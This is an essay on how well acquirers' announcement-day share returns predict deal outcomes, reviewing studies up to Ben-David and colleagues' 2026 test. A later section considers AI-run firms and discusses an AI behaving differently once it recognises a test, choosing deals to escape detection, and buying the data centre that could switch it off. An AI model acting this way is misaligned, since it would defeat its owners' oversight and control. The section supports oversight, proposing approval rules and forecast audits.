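The announcement return is a very poor measure of a single deal's value. In the largest test so far, it was almost unrelated to how American acquisitions turned out. Averages over many deals are more useful, but they are misleading when an announcement also changes investors' opinion of the acquirer's existing business. The best evidence that investors can recognize a bad deal comes from large purchases in the 1970s and early 1980s.

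### Early support from large deals

Healy, Palepu and Ruback (1992), in *Does Corporate Performance Improve After Mergers?*, examined the 50 largest American mergers between 1979 and mid-1984. The merged firms used their assets more productively than others in their industries, which raised their operating cash flow. The increase was larger when investors had reacted more favorably to the announcement, so they seem to have foreseen some of it.

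This comparison measured the reaction as the combined return of acquirer and target, so it is better evidence about synergy than about whether the acquirer's owners gained. The sample was also tiny, with only 42 deals by Ben-David and colleagues' count.

The cash-flow figures may be unreliable too. *Operating Performance Improvements after Corporate Takeovers*, which covers 50 large mergers from 1998 to 2001, argues that accounting biases cause most of the improvements such studies report. But a bias that inflated every merged firm's cash flow equally would not change the relationship between cash flow and share prices.

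In *The Success of Acquisitions*, Kaplan and Weisbach (1990) followed 271 large acquisitions completed between 1971 and 1982. By the end of 1989, the owners had sold or spun off 119 of the purchased businesses, or 44 percent.

Selling a business doesn't prove that buying it was a mistake, since the acquirer may have improved it first or needed the money elsewhere. Kaplan and Weisbach therefore called a purchase unsuccessful only if the seller reported an accounting loss on the sale or the press attributed the sale to poor performance. They could classify 108 of the 119 purchases that were later sold.

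| What happened to the purchase | Number | Average acquirer return |
|---|---|---|
| Sold, unsuccessful | 37 | −4.42% |
| Sold, not classed as unsuccessful | 71 | −0.64% |
| Kept | 152 | −1.11% |

The unsuccessful purchases had much worse announcement returns than the successful ones, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap. But the return predicted failure only roughly. Among purchases that were later sold, Kaplan and Weisbach's estimates imply a 31 percent chance of failure after an announcement return of zero and 40 percent after a return of minus 5 percent. They think the true effect was larger, because misclassified deals would weaken the estimated effect.

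They also argued that if investors could see that a purchase would lose money, the managers probably could too, so those who went ahead must have wanted something other than profit. This overlooks hubris, since an overconfident manager would see the share price fall and decide that investors were wrong.

Mitchell and Lehn also found worse share-price reactions to acquisitions that companies later sold than to those they kept. But Kaplan and Weisbach's result is based on only 37 failures, and a few small European studies have since found no reliable link between announcement returns and later performance.

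### A test on 47,000 deals

In 2026, the *Journal of Finance* published a much larger test by Ben-David and colleagues, who by then included Ruidi Huang. It covers more than 47,000 acquisitions that listed American companies announced from 1980 to 2018. The detailed figures below come from the 2025 working-paper version.

Nobody can observe a deal's NPV directly, so the researchers used other signs of success, including whether the acquirer later had to write down the goodwill from the purchase. Suppose a company pays $500 million for a business whose identifiable assets, minus its debts, are worth $200 million. It records the other $300 million as goodwill. If the business turns out to be worth only $250 million, the company has to write off $250 million of that goodwill.

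A 2001 US accounting rule made companies report goodwill in more detail, so the researchers could trace write-downs to individual purchases by reading the notes to the accounts. Of the 6,128 deals they checked, all announced from 2003 onwards, 906 (14.8 percent) led to a substantial write-down within five years. These write-downs averaged 57 percent of the purchase price.

Impairments seem to indicate real failures. When acquirers reported one with their quarterly earnings, their shares fell by an average of 2.8 percent. Within five years of the deal, 9 percent of acquirers with an impairment were delisted, compared with 2 percent of the others. In a smaller group of impaired deals, 142 CEOs lost their jobs, 58 of them in the year of the impairment or the next. Only 19 lost their jobs in the year the deal closed or the next, so boards seem to respond more to the failure than to the share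 price at the announcement.

The researchers also measured return on assets, which is profit divided by assets. They compared the acquirer with its industry over the three years after the deal, then adjusted for its record over the three years before. Suppose an acquirer beat its industry by 2 percentage points before the deal, and companies with that record typically beat theirs by 1 point afterwards. If this acquirer beats its industry by 1.5 points after the deal, its abnormal return on assets is 0.5 points. The researchers repeated the calculation for the fourth to sixth years, in case synergies took longer to appear.

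Finally, they recorded whether the companies completed the deal. Completion doesn't show that a deal created value, but managers who trust the share price should be more likely to cancel deals that investors dislike.

The table shows each outcome's correlation with the three-day announcement return and with the acquirer's share performance over five years. A correlation of 1 means a perfect relationship, and 0 means none.

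| Outcome | Correlation with announcement return | Correlation with five-year share performance |
|---|---|---|
| No goodwill impairment | −0.004 | 0.252 |
| Return on assets, years 1–3 | 0.003 | 0.221 |
| Return on assets, years 4–6 | −0.010 | 0.257 |
| Deal completed | 0.015 | 0.018 |

Only deal completion had a statistically significant relationship with the announcement return, and that relationship was very weak. After controlling for other features of the deal, a 1 percentage point lower return was associated with a 0.05 percentage point higher chance of cancellation.

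An eleven-day window gave similar results, and so did the combined return of acquirer and target. Leaving out repeat acquirers made no difference either, so investors anticipating the deals is probably not the main reason that announcement returns and later outcomes appear unrelated. The announcement return weakly predicted impairments in the first year and profits in the first two years.

### Are the outcome measures too noisy?

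Impairments and profits are imperfect measures of a deal's success, and managers have some control over both. They can delay a write-down, or avoid one for a while if a healthy business in the same division hides the failure. The researchers reduced this problem by counting only large write-downs and allowing five years for them to appear.

A deal can also look like a failure even though it was good for the acquirer's owners. AOL paid for Time Warner with overpriced shares, so the later write-downs overstated what its shareholders had lost. A company that buys a competitor to avoid collapse may report falling profits even though it would have done worse without the deal.

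But noise alone can't easily explain correlations this close to zero. The correlation between avoiding an impairment and the return on assets over the first three years was 0.13. If these two measures are correlated only because both reflect the deal's success, and do so equally well, each has a correlation of about 0.36 with success (0.36 × 0.36 is about 0.13). An announcement return that predicted success perfectly would then have a correlation of about 0.36 with each measure.

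Announcement returns are an imperfect measure of a deal's success because share prices move for many other reasons. But even if only 2 percent of the variation in these returns reflected the deal's success, their correlation with each outcome would be about 0.05. The sample for return on assets, with 28,710 deals, is large enough to detect a correlation of that size.

The standard this calculation sets for investors is probably too high. The two outcome measures may agree partly because of later events, such as a recession, that hurt the whole company and that investors couldn't have foreseen at the announcement.

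### Looking for deals where the return works

Ben-David and colleagues tested whether the announcement return is informative for some kinds of deals, even if it isn't for deals in general. They tested it against each of the four outcomes in 29 overlapping groups, such as cash deals and purchases of listed companies. It was a statistically significant predictor in the right direction in 19 of the 116 tests, and it predicted at most two of the outcomes in any group. They concluded that it wasn't reliable for any of the groups.

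Yet 19 successes are more than luck would usually produce. If there were no real relationship, about three tests should have succeeded in the right direction and about three in the wrong one, but only one succeeded in the wrong direction. The groups overlap, so the 19 results aren't independent evidence, but they do suggest a weak signal. Higher returns went with fewer impairments in purchases of listed companies and in deals paid for in shares, where acquirers tend to lose most.

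The researchers then combined ten features of deals and acquirers in every possible way, which produced thousands of groups. A search this wide will find some relationships by chance, so they checked whether each one appeared in both an earlier and a later period. For impairments, a relationship appeared in both periods in only 59 of 22,298 groups, or 0.26 percent. But a group could have as few as 30 deals, in which case only a correlation above about 0.36 would be statistically significant, so the search could miss a weak relationship.

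### A simple model does better

To test whether anyone could have predicted how these deals would turn out, Ben-David and colleagues built a model from facts known on the day of the announcement. It included the acquirer's size, debt, cash flow, Tobin's q and recent share performance, as well as the relative size of the deal, the form of payment, and whether the target was listed or in a different industry.

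They estimated the model on earlier deals and used it to predict the outcomes of later ones. Its predictions were related to all four outcomes, while the announcement return predicted only completion. Companies completed 99.0 percent of the deals in the model's most promising tenth and 81.6 percent of those in its least promising tenth. When the researchers ranked deals by announcement return instead, the figures were 95.7 and 93.3 percent.

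The model is still far from precise. It explained about 15 percent of the variation in completion, but only 3 to 4 percent of the variation in impairments and return on assets.

The researchers also compared acquirers' share performance over five years. The 30 percent of acquirers with the best predicted outcomes beat the 30 percent with the worst by 8 to 11 percentage points, depending on which outcome was predicted. Predictions from the announcement return produced a gap of at most 2.8 points, which could be due to chance. But for this comparison, the researchers fitted the model to each year's deals using results that came years later, so investors couldn't have made the same predictions at the time.

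Comparing the model with the announcement return is also a little unfair to the return. Suppose investors already know that a company with heavy debts is likely to have poor profits. Its share price will be low before it announces a deal, and the debt won't make it fall further at the announcement. A model that includes the company's debt will predict the poor profits, but the announcement return won't, even if investors have judged the deal perfectly. This objection doesn't apply to things that investors learn only at the announcement, such as the form of payment.

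### Should managers follow the market's advice?

If the announcement return measured a deal's value, acquirers should do better when they cancel the deals that investors dislike and complete those that investors like. Ben-David and colleagues tested this on deals announced after 2001. For each method, they selected the 30 percent of deals with the strongest case for cancelling and the 30 percent with the strongest case for completing. The table shows the acquirers' average share performance over five years, relative to similar companies.

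| Method | Advice | Followed | Not followed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement return | Cancel | −35% | −15% | −20 points |
| Announcement return | Complete | −1% | −16% | +15 points |
| Simple model | Cancel | −9% | −12% | +3 points |
| Simple model | Complete | +1% | −17% | +18 points |

Adding the two differences gives a loss of 5 points for following the announcement return and a gain of 21 points for following the model. In *The (Missing) Relation Between Acquisition Announcement Returns and Value Creation*, a summary for boards and investors, Ben-David concludes that a board relying on announcement returns would make worse choices than one using a basic checklist.

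The 20-point loss can't show that cancelling these deals was a mistake, because companies that cancel deals differ from those that complete them. Some cancel because they have run out of money. Others have overpriced shares, and Savor and Lu found that such companies did badly after their share offers failed. If the offer exposed the overpricing, the share price would fall at the announcement and keep falling after the cancellation, whether or not the deal was worth doing.

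### Microsoft, Cisco and news about the acquirer

Ben-David and colleagues explain the missing relationship by splitting the change in the acquirer's market value into two parts:

change in value = NPV of the deal + news about the acquirer

The announcement return also reflects what investors infer from the purchase about the acquirer's existing business, such as that a research project has failed. Because most acquirers are much larger than their targets, even a small change in how investors value that business can affect the share price more than the deal itself does.

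Two purchases by Microsoft show the problem.

| | Activision Blizzard (2022) | CyberX (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $68 billion | $0.16 billion |
| Announcement return | +2.42% | +2.25% |
| Implied gain for Microsoft | $55.3 billion | $33.5 billion |
| Implied gain per dollar spent | $0.81 | $209 |

The figure for Activision is high but conceivable. The figure for CyberX would mean that Microsoft paid $160 million for a business that was worth more than $33 billion to it. Almost all of that rise in Microsoft's value must have come from something other than the acquisition.

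To find out how common this is, the researchers assumed that a deal's NPV, whether positive or negative, should be no larger than its price, since the purchase alone could hardly explain a bigger gain or loss. Of 140 purchases by Cisco, 128 (91 percent) had implied gains or losses above this limit. Even if the nine other purchases the researchers left out, because they were relatively large or had extreme returns, had all been within the limit, 86 percent of Cisco's deals would still exceed it.

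Cisco is an extreme case because it was very large and bought many small companies. Across the full sample, about 27 percent of deals had implausible gains or losses. The problem grows with the size of the acquirer. When the target cost $100 million and the acquirer's shares fell, the typical implied loss was less than the purchase price for an acquirer worth $1 billion. For an acquirer worth $100 billion, it could be more than 40 times the price.

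In a regression, the acquirer's size had 6 to 13 times as much influence on the dollar return as the deal's size. For deals that were small relative to the acquirer, the deal's size had no influence. When the two companies were about equally large, the deal accounted for roughly half of the information in the return.

These results show that most announcement returns mainly reflect something other than the deal. That could be news about the acquirer, but it could also be ordinary price movement. Microsoft's market value, for example, often changes by tens of billions of dollars in a few days for no obvious reason. Such movements are also larger in dollars for larger companies, so they would produce the same pattern.

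The evidence from cancelled deals is inconclusive. Among 2,141 cancelled deals, when the acquirer's shares had fallen at the announcement, they rose at the cancellation only 53 percent of the time. That is consistent with the fall reflecting news about the acquirer, but also with random price movements, which wouldn't reverse either.

### Do averages survive?

Averaging over many deals mostly removes random noise, but it doesn't remove the effect of news about the acquirers that tends to be good or bad across a whole group of deals. Suppose each deal in a group adds 0.5 percent to the acquirer's value, but the acquirers pay in shares and investors respond by cutting their estimate of the existing business by 2 percent on average. The average return will be about minus 1.5 percent. Studying more deals will make that estimate more precise, but it won't remove the error of 2 percentage points.

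This could distort many of the usual conclusions about which deals are best. Ben-David and colleagues sorted deals into 16 groups by form of payment, type of target, the acquirer's size and the deal's relative size. Small acquirers that bought relatively large unlisted companies without paying entirely in cash had the best average announcement return, 2.8 percent. But 25 percent of these deals led to an impairment, the highest rate of any group. Large acquirers that bought relatively large listed companies without paying entirely in cash had the worst average announcement return, minus 2.6 percent. Only 16 percent of these deals led to an impairment, and the acquirers' later return on assets was slightly above average.

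According to Ben-David's summary, the group with the best announcement returns had the worst outcomes of all 16 groups. In the 2025 version, that group has the worst impairments but ranks 14th across all four outcomes. The impairment figures are also biased against relatively large purchases, because they cover only companies whose write-downs came to at least 5 percent of their assets, a threshold that a large purchase can reach more easily. The bias can't fully explain the group's poor results, though, since its return on assets was also below average.

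Resale prices give some independent support for the overall averages. Kaplan and Weisbach found comparable resale prices for 58 of the businesses that acquirers later sold. Adjusted for the rise in the stock market, the average resale price was about 90 percent of what the acquirer had paid and 143 percent of the target's market value before the bid. This fits the usual finding that acquirers lose a little while targets gain more. But the resale prices leave out the profits that the businesses earned in the meantime and the money that the acquirers invested in them. Sellers may also have benefited from unusually high prices in the 1980s.

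Comparisons between similar deals are more reliable than comparisons between different types of deal. If two groups of similar companies make cash purchases of similar size, the news about the acquirers may be much the same in both groups, in which case the difference in average returns will mostly reflect the deals. But researchers can't observe that news, so they can't be sure it cancels out.

Some of the news about the acquirer reflected in an announcement return is useful for detecting empire-building. Suppose a small, harmless purchase convinces investors that the CEO will waste money on larger ones. The share price will fall by far more than the deal could lose. The fall reflects investors' new view of the CEO, though it is a poor measure of this deal's NPV.

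### Why did older studies find a relationship?

The older studies may have found a relationship because they covered an earlier period. When Ben-David and colleagues split their sample by decade, the announcement return predicted return on assets over the first three years for deals from 1980 to 1990, but not for later deals. Kaplan and Weisbach's deals and most of those in Healy and colleagues' study date from the 1970s and early 1980s. It isn't clear why the relationship would have disappeared, and because Ben-David and colleagues tested several decades and outcomes, one significant result could be luck.

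The older studies also concentrated on large deals. The median target in Kaplan and Weisbach's study cost about a quarter of the acquirer's market value, so the purchase should have visibly affected the share price. Deal size can't be the full explanation, because Ben-David and colleagues' impairment test also left out deals worth less than 5 percent of the acquirer and still showed no relationship overall.

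The period over which the return is measured may also matter. Kaplan and Weisbach followed the share price until five days after the final bid, so their measure included investors' reactions to any higher offers. When Ben-David and colleagues extended their own window until after the deal closed, lower returns did go with more impairments. But a 1-point fall in the return raised the chance of an impairment by only 0.09 points, and some of that effect may have come from other news during the 74 days that an average deal took to close.

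The results are therefore less contradictory than they look. A sharp fall in a company's share price after it announces a purchase is some evidence of a bad deal if the purchase is relatively large, but almost none if it is small. The 2026 article seems to have no published reply yet.

### How much must the target improve?

Another way to judge a deal is to ask what the acquirer must achieve to justify the price. In *Measuring the Quality of Mergers and Acquisitions*, Ellahie, Hshieh and Zhang (2024) estimate the smallest increase in the target's return on equity that would let the acquirer break even, which they call the implied return-on-equity improvement. Return on equity is a company's profit divided by the accounting value of its owners' stake.

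As a simplified example, suppose profits stay the same forever and all go to the owners. A target has $400 million of equity in its accounts and earns $40 million a year, a 10 percent return on equity. Investors require 8 percent a year on their money, so the business is worth $40 million divided by 0.08, or $500 million. To break even, an acquirer needs yearly profits equal to 8 percent of the price it pays.

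| Price | Profit needed each year | Return on equity needed | Implied improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| $550 million | $44 million | 11% | 1 point |
| $650 million | $52 million | 13% | 3 points |
| $800 million | $64 million | 16% | 6 points |

If the acquirer can raise the return on equity to only 12 percent, the business will earn $48 million a year and be worth $600 million. The acquirer gains $50 million at the lowest price in the table, but loses $50 million at the middle one and $200 million at the highest.

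Ellahie and colleagues calculated this measure for a large sample of acquisitions from 1980 to 2018. Over the first three years, growth in the acquirer's return on equity was 11 percentage points lower after deals that required a large improvement than after those that required a small one. Acquirers in the more demanding deals also had higher operating costs and larger, more frequent goodwill impairments.

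Unlike the announcement return, this measure doesn't reflect investors' opinion of the acquirer. According to Ben-David and colleagues, investors don't fully take it into account at the announcement, so it can add information that the share price lacks. But it shows only how much improvement is needed to justify the purchase price, and some acquirers can achieve a large improvement, for example by replacing a target's poor managers. Return on equity is also an imperfect guide to value, because a company can raise it with a deal that has a negative NPV, for instance by borrowing heavily to pay for the purchase.

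The required improvement tended to be larger when the acquirer's CEO was overconfident or had incentives poorly aligned with shareholders' interests, and when synergies were hard to estimate. It was smaller when acquirers had more financial discipline and investigated their targets more carefully. A price that requires a large improvement is therefore a reason to question a deal, but it can't show whether the CEO is building an empire or sincerely expects too much.

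## Could market reactions expose an AI-run firm that buys growth for its own sake?

A falling share price could expose such a firm only if its shares were listed and its purchases were large and unexpected. A listed firm could still waste a lot of money on small purchases without a visible reaction, and it could learn to choose deals that investors like. Owners would probably learn more by checking each purchase against the forecast that justified it, and by deciding on large purchases themselves.

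### What Steve controls

Steve, the network of AI agents that runs three online businesses for Skyfall AI, isn't building an empire, because Skyfall makes the acquisitions. *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (Gil, 2026) reports that Skyfall invites owners on its website to sell their businesses. According to BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada* (2026), Skyfall wanted small software businesses run by their owners alone or with one to five workers.

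Inside the businesses, Steve has more freedom. Before it acts, a program called a policy engine checks the type of decision, the cost and the effect on customers against a list of rules. According to Skyfall AI, Steve then goes ahead, goes ahead and notifies the owner, waits for approval, or has to drop the idea. For example, an owner might let Steve issue refunds of up to $30 and keep control of larger ones. The owner sets some of the rules, and the system learns others over time.

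Steve also changes its own code. Stanciuc describes a website update that two agents kept handing back and forth because neither took responsibility and one lacked the access to make the change. Steve then changed its rules so that a coordinating agent settles such disagreements. Skyfall says these changes must stay within the owner's limits. If an owner ever let such a system buy companies, it would be very important that those limits held.

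The results so far are little evidence of whether the purchases were good. At the time of Skyfall's November 2026 announcement, Steve had been running two businesses for a little over two months and the third for a week. The first business more than doubled its monthly revenue over a quarter that may include some weeks before Steve took over. The second had declined for five years before its revenue stabilized. The announcement gives neither profits nor purchase prices. A business can double its revenue and still lose money, for example by spending more on advertising than the new customers bring in.

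Some investors buy firms to automate them. PYMNTS's *Buy the Firm, Then Rebuild It With AI* (2026) describes Current, which has bought 48 local accounting firms in the United States, and Dwelly, a London startup that has raised $263 million since February to buy rental agencies. AI does much of the work after the purchase, but unlike in an AI-run firm, people decide what to buy. If these companies buy too much, the usual explanations about managers' pay, prestige and overconfidence apply.

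### How to test for a preference for growth

AI systems have run businesses in several experiments. Gil mentions a vending machine that Anthropic let its Claude model run, and a café in Stockholm where the company Andon Labs put an AI in charge. Skyfall built a simulated amusement park and found in late 2025 that human players ran it several times better than the leading language-model agents, though newer models may do better.

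Running a business well is different from knowing when to stop expanding it. To test for a preference for growth, a researcher could give an AI $1 million, tell it to make its owner as rich as possible, and offer it these invented choices.

| Choice | Cost | Added yearly revenue | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy business A | $1 million | $800,000 | $0.7 million |
| Buy business B | $1 million | $300,000 | $1.2 million |
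| Return the cash | none | none | $1 million |

An AI that buys business A may have misjudged its value, which would be the equivalent of hubris. The researcher could check this by asking a fresh copy of the system to value the business without offering it the purchase. If the copy also values it at $0.7 million, misjudgement becomes less likely and a preference for growth more likely. The researcher could repeat the test hundreds of times with different businesses, which nobody can do with a human chief executive. The main weakness is that the AI might recognize the test and choose differently when real money is involved.

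The instruction matters too. An AI told to raise revenue *should* buy business A, so the fault would then lie in the instruction.

### What the signal needs

A share-price reaction can reveal wasteful buying only if several conditions hold at once. The table compares Skyfall with an imagined listed company that lets an AI choose its acquisitions.

| Condition | Skyfall | A large listed AI-run firm |
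|---|---|---|
| The shares trade on a market | No | Yes |
| Traders know enough to judge the deal | Unlikely, as it hides the businesses' names | Sometimes, but less often for small private targets |
| The deal is a surprise | Partly, as it announced a plan to buy five more | Less so with each purchase |
| The deal is large relative to the buyer | Unknown | Rarely, if it buys many small firms |
| The owners can act on the reaction | Yes, as Skyfall controls Steve | Only if they can block deals or replace the system |

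Deal size is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose a firm overpays so badly that it loses 20 cents of every dollar it spends. If its ordinary three-day returns have a standard deviation of 3.5 percent, only a fall of about 7 percent would clearly stand out. The purchase would have to cost 35 percent of the firm's market value to cause a fall that large.

Suppose the firm spends only 0.1 percent of its value on each purchase, and each purchase lowers the share price by 0.02 percent. The firm would have to make about 120,000 purchases before the average fall was twice its standard error, and by then it would have spent 120 times its own value.

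Traders might know more about an AI's decisions than they do about a chief executive's. Skyfall plans public dashboards that show each business's goals, decisions and results without revealing its name. A listed firm that published such a record under its own name would give investors an unusually good view of why it made an acquisition. But if traders relied on the same AI models as the firm, they might make the same mistakes in valuing the target, and the share price would then hold steady despite the error.

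A private owner like Skyfall can change Steve's rules or switch Steve off, so it has little need for a market signal. Shareholders of a large listed company need the signal more, but they often can't do much with it, because hostile takeovers rarely follow a single bad purchase.

### How much should one fall count?

Suppose 10 percent of acquirers are empire-builders, and a marked fall in the share price follows 40 percent of their deals and 25 percent of other acquirers' deals. These figures are assumed, because nobody can observe motives directly, but the overall frequency of falls is realistic. Quariguasi Frota Neto, Bozos and colleagues (2025), in *Are acquirer stock price reactions to M&A announcements in any way predictable?*, studied 9,517 announcements by listed American companies from 1992 to 2022. The average return was 1.1 percent, with a standard deviation of 7.65 percent, so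 if returns followed a bell curve, about a quarter would be worse than minus 4 percent.

The table shows what would happen with 1,000 acquirers.

| Group | Empire-builders | Others | Share who are empire-builders |
|---|---|---|---|
| All acquirers | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Marked fall after one deal | 40 | 225 | 15% |
| No marked fall after one deal | 60 | 675 | 8% |
| Marked falls after five deals in a row | 1.0 | 0.9 | 54% |

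One marked fall in the acquirer's share price raises the probability of empire-building from 10 to 15 percent, so an owner who dismissed the manager because of it would be wrong about 85 percent of the time. For a single fall to raise the probability to 50 percent, marked falls would have to be nine times as common after empire-builders' deals as after others'. The absence of a fall also gives the owner little assurance that the manager is not an empire-builder.

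Five share-price falls in a row look much more convincing, but an owner who waited for them would miss 99 empire-builders in every hundred.

The 54 percent figure also depends on the five reactions being independent, and they aren't. Investors who distrust a firm after its first deal will tend to mark down its shares after the next one, whatever its motives. Suppose that after a first marked fall, the chance of another at each later deal is 80 percent if the firm is an empire-builder and 70 percent if it isn't. Five falls in a row then raise the probability that it is an empire-builder to only 23 percent. If the later falls only repeated investors' first judgement, the probability would stay at 15 percent, its level after the first fall.

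AI-run firms might offer a way around this problem. Companies with different chief executives have different decision-makers, but many companies could run on the same AI system. If 400 listed firms did so and each announced a purchase, their average return would be precise enough to reveal a modest loss and would be evidence about the system itself. It would also reflect investors' other beliefs about companies that use the system, so researchers would need to compare it with returns on similar purchases by other firms.

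### When the firm chooses deals to please investors

A firm that can predict how investors will react to acquisitions can avoid the deals that would expose it. Quariguasi Frota Neto and colleagues tested how well machine learning can predict these reactions. They used six methods to forecast reactions from facts available before the announcement, including the size of the acquirer and the deal, the form of payment and the state of the economy. They tested the forecasts on deals outside the training data.

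The best forecasting method explained at most 2.5 percent of the variation in returns, and the three simplest did no better than predicting the average return every time. The most useful predictors included the acquirer's size, the deal's dollar value, and the deal's size relative to the acquirer.

Even a weak forecast could help a firm with many deals to choose from. If a method explains 2.5 percent of the variation in returns, its forecasts have a correlation of about 0.16 with the actual returns. If a firm chose the deal with the highest forecast out of ten, and returns varied as much across those deals as in the study, its expected return would be about 1.9 percentage points higher than if it chose at random. The real gain would be smaller, because part of the forecast comes from the acquirer's size, which is the same for all ten deals. But a more capable AI with better data might forecast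 more accurately than these methods did.

If this selection reduced the empire-builders' rate of marked falls in the earlier example from 40 to 25 percent, such falls would be as common after their deals as after other acquirers' deals. Observing one would then leave the probability of empire-building at 10 percent.

The researchers present forecasting investors' reactions as a help to managers, who might drop a deal that investors are likely to dislike, pay for less of it in shares, announce it alongside good earnings, or explain the synergies better. Some of these changes could benefit the owners, as dropping a bad deal does. Announcing a deal alongside good earnings changes only the reaction, and outsiders then can't separate the effects of the two pieces of news. The researchers also note that managers may already inflate the reaction by publishing overly favorable news before a deal.

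Choosing deals by their expected market reaction could even lead a firm to make worse ones. In the 2026 study of 47,000 acquisitions, the group with the best average announcement returns also had the highest rate of goodwill impairments. An AI that learned from past reactions would favor that group.

During a boom, traders may also bid up a fast-growing company because they expect to resell the shares at a higher price. Long-term owners gain nothing from this if the company's acquisitions lose money. An AI targeting the share price would have a reason to keep buying companies for as long as the boom lasted.

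A profitable purchase can also weaken human control. Suppose an AI-run firm buys the data-center company that hosts its AI system. The premium is $30 million and the savings are worth $50 million, so shareholders gain $20 million and the share price rightly rises. But the owners have lost an independent supplier that could have switched the system off at their request. This loss of control lowers the announcement return only if investors expect it to cost them money.

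### Checks that owners can make themselves

The simplest precaution is to require a person's approval for every acquisition. Skyfall's policy engine could already enforce such a rule. A limit on the size of each purchase is weaker, because an AI that is allowed to spend $100,000 at a time without asking could spend $10 million on 100 purchases. The limit should therefore cover total spending over a period, such as a year.

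Before approving a purchase, the owner can work out how much the target's profits must improve to justify the price. The AI can then state how likely it thinks that improvement is by a given date. Skyfall says that Steve's proposals can already include a forecast, a time frame and a confidence level, and that Steve later compares the forecast with the result. Basing the forecast on the purchase price matters because otherwise the AI could set itself an easy goal.

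An audit that compares the AI's forecasts with the results can quickly produce strong evidence. Suppose an AI buys ten businesses and gives each an 80 percent chance of reaching the required profit, but only three do. If the forecasts were sound and the results independent, the chance of three or fewer successes would be less than one in a thousand. In this example, the owner would learn more from auditing ten purchases than from thousands of share-price reactions to small deals.

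A recession could hurt several of the acquired businesses at once, so the auditor should compare them with similar businesses that the AI didn't buy. Someone other than the AI has to measure the profits. Even then, a poor record shows only that the AI's forecasts were too optimistic, which could be an honest error.

How a firm handles failed acquisitions may help show whether its manager values size for its own sake. A manager who puts the owners first and accepts that a purchase has failed should sell it if someone else would pay more than it is worth to the firm, while a manager who values size has a reason to keep it. Keeping it isn't conclusive evidence, since an overconfident manager may also hold on in the hope of a recovery. The owner could ask the AI for a new forecast each year and check whether it recommends a sale when its own figures show the firm would gain from one.

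These are sensible precautions, but the case for them here rests mostly on reasoning. Shareholder votes have more direct evidence behind them.

### Votes on large purchases in Britain

Until July 2024, companies on London's main market needed their shareholders' approval for any large acquisition. An acquisition counted as large if the target's assets, profits or capital were at least 25 percent of the acquirer's, or if the price was at least 25 percent of the acquirer's market value.

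*Does Mandatory Shareholder Voting Prevent Bad Acquisitions?* (Becht, Polo and Rossi, 2016) covers a random half of the acquisitions that such companies announced from 1992 to 2010. It excludes financial companies and purchases worth less than 5 percent of the acquirer. The table covers completed deals, and its last row includes only those close to the threshold, priced at 15 to 35 percent of the acquirer's market value.

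| | Vote required | No vote required |
|---|---|---|
| Completed deals | 332 | 777 |
| Average three-day return | +2.5% | +0.8% |
| Average dollar return | +$41.2 million | −$3.9 million |
| Total dollar return | +$13.6 billion | −$3.0 billion |
| Average return close to the threshold | +3.0% | +0.8% |

The last row is the most informative because the deals in it were of similar size. Becht and colleagues also combined all four ratios into one measure and found that returns jumped at the point where a vote became compulsory. Companies didn't seem to be shrinking their deals to avoid the rule, since deals didn't cluster just below the threshold.

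Yet shareholders approved every deal that reached a vote. The researchers think the prospect of a vote made managers offer less. For listed targets close to the threshold, the average premium was 33 percent when the acquirer needed a vote and 53 percent when it didn't. On a purchase costing a quarter of the acquirer's value, that difference would save about 3 percent of the acquirer's value, roughly the size of the gap in returns. But the evidence on premiums is thin. Most targets were private, so they had no market price to calculate a premium from, and the difference in average premiums is only weakly significant. Across all the listed targets, the median premium was higher when a vote was required.

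Withdrawn bids fit the same explanation. Of the 20 bids that needed a vote and were withdrawn, 16 lost to a rival that offered more, and 14 of those rivals weren't subject to the British rule.

A 2010 case shows what a shareholder vote can add to a share-price reaction. When the British insurer Prudential announced it would buy the Asian life-insurance business of the American insurer AIG, its shares fell 22 percent in two days relative to the market. A firm that advises investors on how to vote recommended rejecting the deal, and a hedge fund publicly objected. Prudential's chief executive tried to lower the price, AIG refused, and the deal collapsed. Prudential's shares then recovered almost all of their loss.

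In the same year, the American food company Kraft bid for Cadbury, a British chocolate maker. Warren Buffett, Kraft's largest shareholder with 9.4 percent, thought the price was too high. Kraft at first needed a shareholder vote under New York Stock Exchange rules because it planned to issue many new shares. After Buffett objected, it changed the financing and no longer needed the vote.

The British study judges deals by their announcement returns, which is a weakness here. Comparing deals of similar size removes some distortions, but a company that needs a shareholder vote has to persuade its shareholders, so its announcement contains more information about the deal's benefits. Part of the higher return could therefore come from better presentation. Thorburn points out in *Does Mandatory Shareholder Voting Prevent Bad Acquisitions?*, a discussion of the study, that the average return was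 positive even without a vote. The findings are better evidence that votes improve the price acquirers pay than that votes stop disastrous deals.

Britain has since abolished the requirement, through listing rules that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), its financial markets regulator, introduced on July 29, 2024. In *PS24/6* (2024), the FCA said it wanted to attract more companies to London and remove obstacles to their growth. According to Simmons & Simmons' *New UK Listing Rules* (2025), a significant purchase now needs a vote only if it counts as a reverse takeover, in which the target is larger than the acquirer or the deal fundamentally changes the acquirer's business, board or control. Other large purchases require only a detailed announcement.

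Norton Rose Fulbright's *What will the new UK listing regime mean for M&A* says the old rule put British companies at a potential disadvantage in auctions against bidders listed elsewhere, since a seller may prefer a buyer who doesn't need shareholder approval. Becht and colleagues' withdrawn bids are consistent with that, but losing an auction is good for the bidder's shareholders if the winning price is too high. MoneyWeek's *FCA makes sweeping changes to UK listing rules* quotes the head of the investor group ICGN, who complained that the regulator had ignored investors' concerns about losing the vote.

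Disclosure may be a weak substitute. The FCA's *Primary Market Bulletin 64* reviews how companies have used the new rules, and a law firm's summary on Mondaq reports that the regulator found some of their risk explanations too generic. An AI could write a detailed and persuasive announcement at almost no cost, so shareholders would learn little about the deal from its length or polish.

Requiring a vote on each large purchase would still let an AI-run firm buy hundreds of small companies without one. Shareholders could prevent this by requiring a vote once the year's purchases together passed a set fraction of the firm's value. The rule would also have to apply however the firm paid, or an AI could avoid the vote as Kraft did, by paying with more cash and fewer shares.
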